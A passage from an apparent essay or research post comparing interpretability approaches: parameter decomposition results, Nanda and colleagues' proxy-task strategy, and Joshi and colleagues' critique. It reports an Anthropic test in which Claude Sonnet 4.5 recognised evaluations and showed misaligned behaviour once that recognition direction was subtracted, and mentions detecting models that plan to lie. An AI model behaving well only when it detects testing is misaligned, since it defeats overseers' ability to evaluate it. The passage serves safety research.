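The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces kept, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces could do much more damage. When a search was run for damaging combinations, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't be desirable, but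 pieces that matter in a carefully chosen combination are not simply irrelevant.

VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although VPD performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. The VPD work is the largest demonstration of this kind of decomposition on a full language model, but Chinchilla has about 1,000 times as many parameters as that model.

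### Judging interpretability by its uses

Nanda and colleagues responded to these difficulties by giving up complete reverse-engineering as their team's main goal. They recommend choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, and starting with the simplest method that might work.

Their main example is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers only partly understood the model, and sparse autoencoders, after years of research, did no better than this simple method.

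Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the argument. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstructed activations, without learning whether the improvements were useful. On practical tasks, classifiers built from the networks' features mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones, although the team had expected them to do better. The features did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

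Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning for results within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, whose uses are hard to foresee. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by practical results too, but they don't say it should stop.

Joshi and colleagues make a different objection, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy but fail on the real problem. They cite the failure of classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features when the data change. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should carry over. They recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well, then collecting data in which the relevant concepts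 vary separately.

In the Sonnet example, subtracting the direction may have stopped the model from recognising the test, or it may have made the model behave worse for some unrelated reason. Either could produce the 8%. Nanda and colleagues call this problem a core difficulty of such work. One way to separate the two explanations would be to subtract the same direction in situations the model already takes to be real. If the direction affects only the recognition of tests, the model's behaviour there should stay the same.

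I think the two positions are closer than they look. Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy can mislead, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their plan to lie. They also count a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. Joshi and colleagues add that the prediction should be one that distinguishes between the rival explanations.
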